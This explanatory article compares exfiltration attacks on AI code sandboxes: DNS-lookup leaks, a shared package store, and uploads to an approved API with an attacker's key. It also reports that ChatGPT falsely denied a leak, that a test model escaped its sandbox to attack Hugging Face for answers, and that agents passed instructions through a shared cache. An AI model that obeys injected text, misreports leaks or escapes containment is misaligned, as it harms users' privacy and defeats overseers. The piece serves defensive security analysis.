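If OpenAI had given every GPT session its own container in 2023, as Rehberger recommended, a vacation-planning GPT made by a stranger could not have opened a finance CSV from another chat. Separate containers would have protected users less if they gave a file directly to a malicious GPT or opened a hostile web page in the same chat as the file. In those cases, the file stays private only if nothing can send its contents elsewhere.

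Between October 2025 and September 2026, Rehberger and the security company Check Point published three ways of getting data out of a container. All three would have worked regardless of how many containers each user had.

### Name lookups

OpenAI had blocked the container's internet access, and Check Point Research failed to reach outside servers from it, but the container could still look up website names. Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS servers forward the request until it reaches one that the name's owner controls, so the owner can see the exact name requested. If code in the container puts private data into the names it looks up, a little at a time, the owner can reassemble the data without the container ever connecting to the owner's server.

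Check Point demonstrated this in its March 30, 2026 report with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, but the researchers' server received that assessment and the patient's name. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

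According to Check Point, the model assumed the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer. ChatGPT therefore never showed the approval dialog that appears when a GPT's action sends data to an outside service. Because ChatGPT gave a false answer, asking it is also a poor way to find out whether a file has leaked.

The victim only had to open the GPT and use it as intended. In an ordinary chat, the victim had to paste in a malicious prompt, which an attacker might advertise as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features. Every later message could then leak. The channel could carry little data, but an attacker could tell the model to send a few lines of conclusions, such as a name and a diagnosis, instead of whole documents.

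Replies to lookups can also carry data, and the researchers used them to send commands into the container and read the results, which gave them remote control of it. Those commands bypassed the model and its safety checks, and nothing appeared in the chat. In Rehberger's 2023 demonstration, the model had to carry out each step.

A separate container would not have protected the patient, because the doctor GPT took a file that the user had given it in the same session.

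OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own. It finished deploying the fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published.

### A package service shared by every account

The boundary between accounts held in the earlier tests by Rehberger and by Su and colleagues. But in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published by Check Point Research on September 8, 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev showed that containers belonging to different accounts could exchange data.

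The channel ran through an internal store of software packages, built on JFrog Artifactory. OpenAI ran the store because code often needs extra packages and it did not want containers to fetch them from the public internet. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that a container's credentials also let it attach properties, which are short pieces of data, to items in the store. Another account's container could read those properties. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers read a property from the second account moments after writing it from the first, and split larger data into chunks.

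The attacker still needed prompt injection, because they could not browse a stranger's /mnt/data and the victim's own ChatGPT session had to collect the data and leave it in the store. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes three ways to deliver the instruction: the victim could paste a prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained it, or use a malicious GPT. After that, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, picked up a task from the store, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker.

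In the demonstration, ChatGPT's task was to retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The only sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail. Divya also lists uploaded files as data at risk. This is very plausible because the code that wrote to the store ran in the same container as the files, but the demonstration took email rather than files.

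Adding containers would not have closed this channel, because each new one would have used the same store. OpenAI could have closed it by letting containers download packages but not write anything another account could read. Instead, it retired the whole Artifactory instance, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published its findings.

According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point traces both its finding and the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to this service. Willison recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Check Point says it had demonstrated the weakness before that activity began. The press coverage doesn't specify when OpenAI received the report, so it is unclear whether the company was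 warned in time to act.

Willison also quotes Matthew Green, who wrote that agents in separate sandboxes had found they could leave each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. So such a channel can matter even without an outside attacker.

### An approved destination

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, let its version of Code Interpreter use the network. By default it could reach only a short list of approved sites, which the settings described as package managers. Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025, points out that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

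Anyone, including an attacker, can have an account with that service. The API accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key comes with the request. An attacker who supplied their own key could therefore have Claude upload a victim's files to the attacker's account, using a destination that Anthropic had approved.

To test this, Rehberger hid instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarize it, as a victim might. Claude retrieved the user's most recent earlier conversation, saved it as a file in the container and uploaded it to the attacker's account. Although the data came from a conversation and not from a file the user had uploaded, it was an ordinary file in the container by the time Claude sent it.

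According to its documentation, the API accepted uploads of up to 30 MB, roughly five million words of plain text, and an attacker could send several files.

Rehberger's attack worked on his first attempt. Claude then refused the instructions for some time, apparently because the attacker's key looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually made the instructions look harmless enough to work again, and did not publish the final version. The refusals made the attack take more work, but the route it used stayed open throughout.

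Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. He disagreed because the leak depended on the default network settings, which Anthropic could change without touching the model. On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that researchers should report such leaks as vulnerabilities and blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure.

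That settled how Anthropic would classify the report, but it did not yet protect anyone. Anthropic still told users in its documentation to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic later adopted essentially that solution in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that works on a folder the user selects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a similar attack reported by an outside party, in which a malicious file in the folder contained both the instructions and the attacker's key. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, or simulated computer, and a proxy inside it now accepts API requests only if they carry that session's own token. It is less clear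 what Anthropic changed in the tool that Rehberger had tested.

According to the same post, Claude's web version gives each session its own temporary file storage. If it already did so in October 2025, Rehberger's attack worked against nearly the same arrangement he had recommended to OpenAI two years earlier.

Google's coding tool Antigravity had a more obvious version of the problem. Willison reported in November 2025 that its browser's default list of approved sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it.

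### What separate containers fix

| What failed | How the data got out | Would separate containers have stopped it? | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage in ChatGPT, reported in 2023 | One GPT could read files that the user had given to another | Yes | OpenAI addressed it in May 2024 |
| A leftover network path in ChatGPT, published in March 2026 | Code hid data in name lookups | No | OpenAI completed a fix on February 20, 2026 |
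| A shared service in ChatGPT, published in September 2026 | Code left data in a package store that other accounts could read | No | OpenAI retired the store |
| An approved destination in Claude, published in October 2025 | Code uploaded files to the attacker's account | No | Anthropic accepted the report, and later added an account check in Cowork |

Only the shared storage gave a GPT access to files it should not have been able to open. In the other cases, the session had legitimate access to the data, and the failure was that it passed the data on. OpenAI and Anthropic had to fix those routes one by one, and the fixes had little in common. For example, a rule against name lookups would not have stopped uploads to Anthropic's API, and an account check on that API would not have stopped leaks through the package store.

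Separate containers still limit how much a successful attack can take. In the shared container that Embrace The Red described in 2024, a doctor GPT with a working way to send data out could have taken the finance CSV along with the lab results. With its own container, it could take only the files in that session.

That limit applies only to what is inside the container, though. Rehberger's attack on Claude took an old conversation and Check Point's took email, both of which the assistant fetched from outside the container. As people connect more accounts to ChatGPT or Claude, the container boundary covers less of their private data.

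### The case for sandboxes

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it is "unlikely to ever be fully solved" (quoted in eSecurity Planet). That makes it important to limit what a hijacked model can reach, and a sandbox is the most direct way to do so.

Anthropic makes this argument with figures from its own products. In a prompt injection test by the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. These are good results for a model, but they are not reliable enough to protect someone's medical records.

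Anthropic did much worse in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. The pasted prompts in Check Point's attacks on ChatGPT also come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network access would have stopped this.

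An alternative is to ask the user for permission. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. This might well have exposed the hidden Gmail request, since a user who had asked about something else would have reason to wonder why ChatGPT was trying to access their email. But people get used to such requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

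NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers it mandatory to restrict network access and block file writes outside the agent's workspace to defend against indirect prompt injection. It says that blocking access to arbitrary sites prevents exfiltration "without additional exploits". Check Point's findings fit that qualification. OpenAI had already blocked ordinary web requests, so the researchers had to find an overlooked lookup service and a writable package store.

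Rehberger also favors sandboxes, despite having found many ways around their protections. In August 2026 he advised people to run unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, restrict their network access and monitor them. Willison quotes this advice and agrees with it. Rehberger was writing about agents that may run on a person's own computer, where a sandbox also protects everything else on the machine. His advice to restrict network access applies just as well to Code Interpreter.

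Isolation and monitoring can conflict. Anthropic found that the virtual machine isolating Cowork also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterward, too late to stop an upload, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

Rehberger also advises people to keep home directories, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and cloud credentials away from the agent. This is the most dependable protection, because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. Developers can often do this without losing functionality. In the sandbox servers that Willison released in November 2026, a proxy can add the real credential to a request, so the agent can use a service without having access to the credential itself.

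Code Interpreter has to open a spreadsheet to analyze it, but users can first remove what the analysis doesn't need. If the patient in Check Point's demonstration had deleted their name from the PDF and not typed it into the chat, the doctor GPT could have interpreted the results just as well, and the attacker would have received an assessment without the patient's name.
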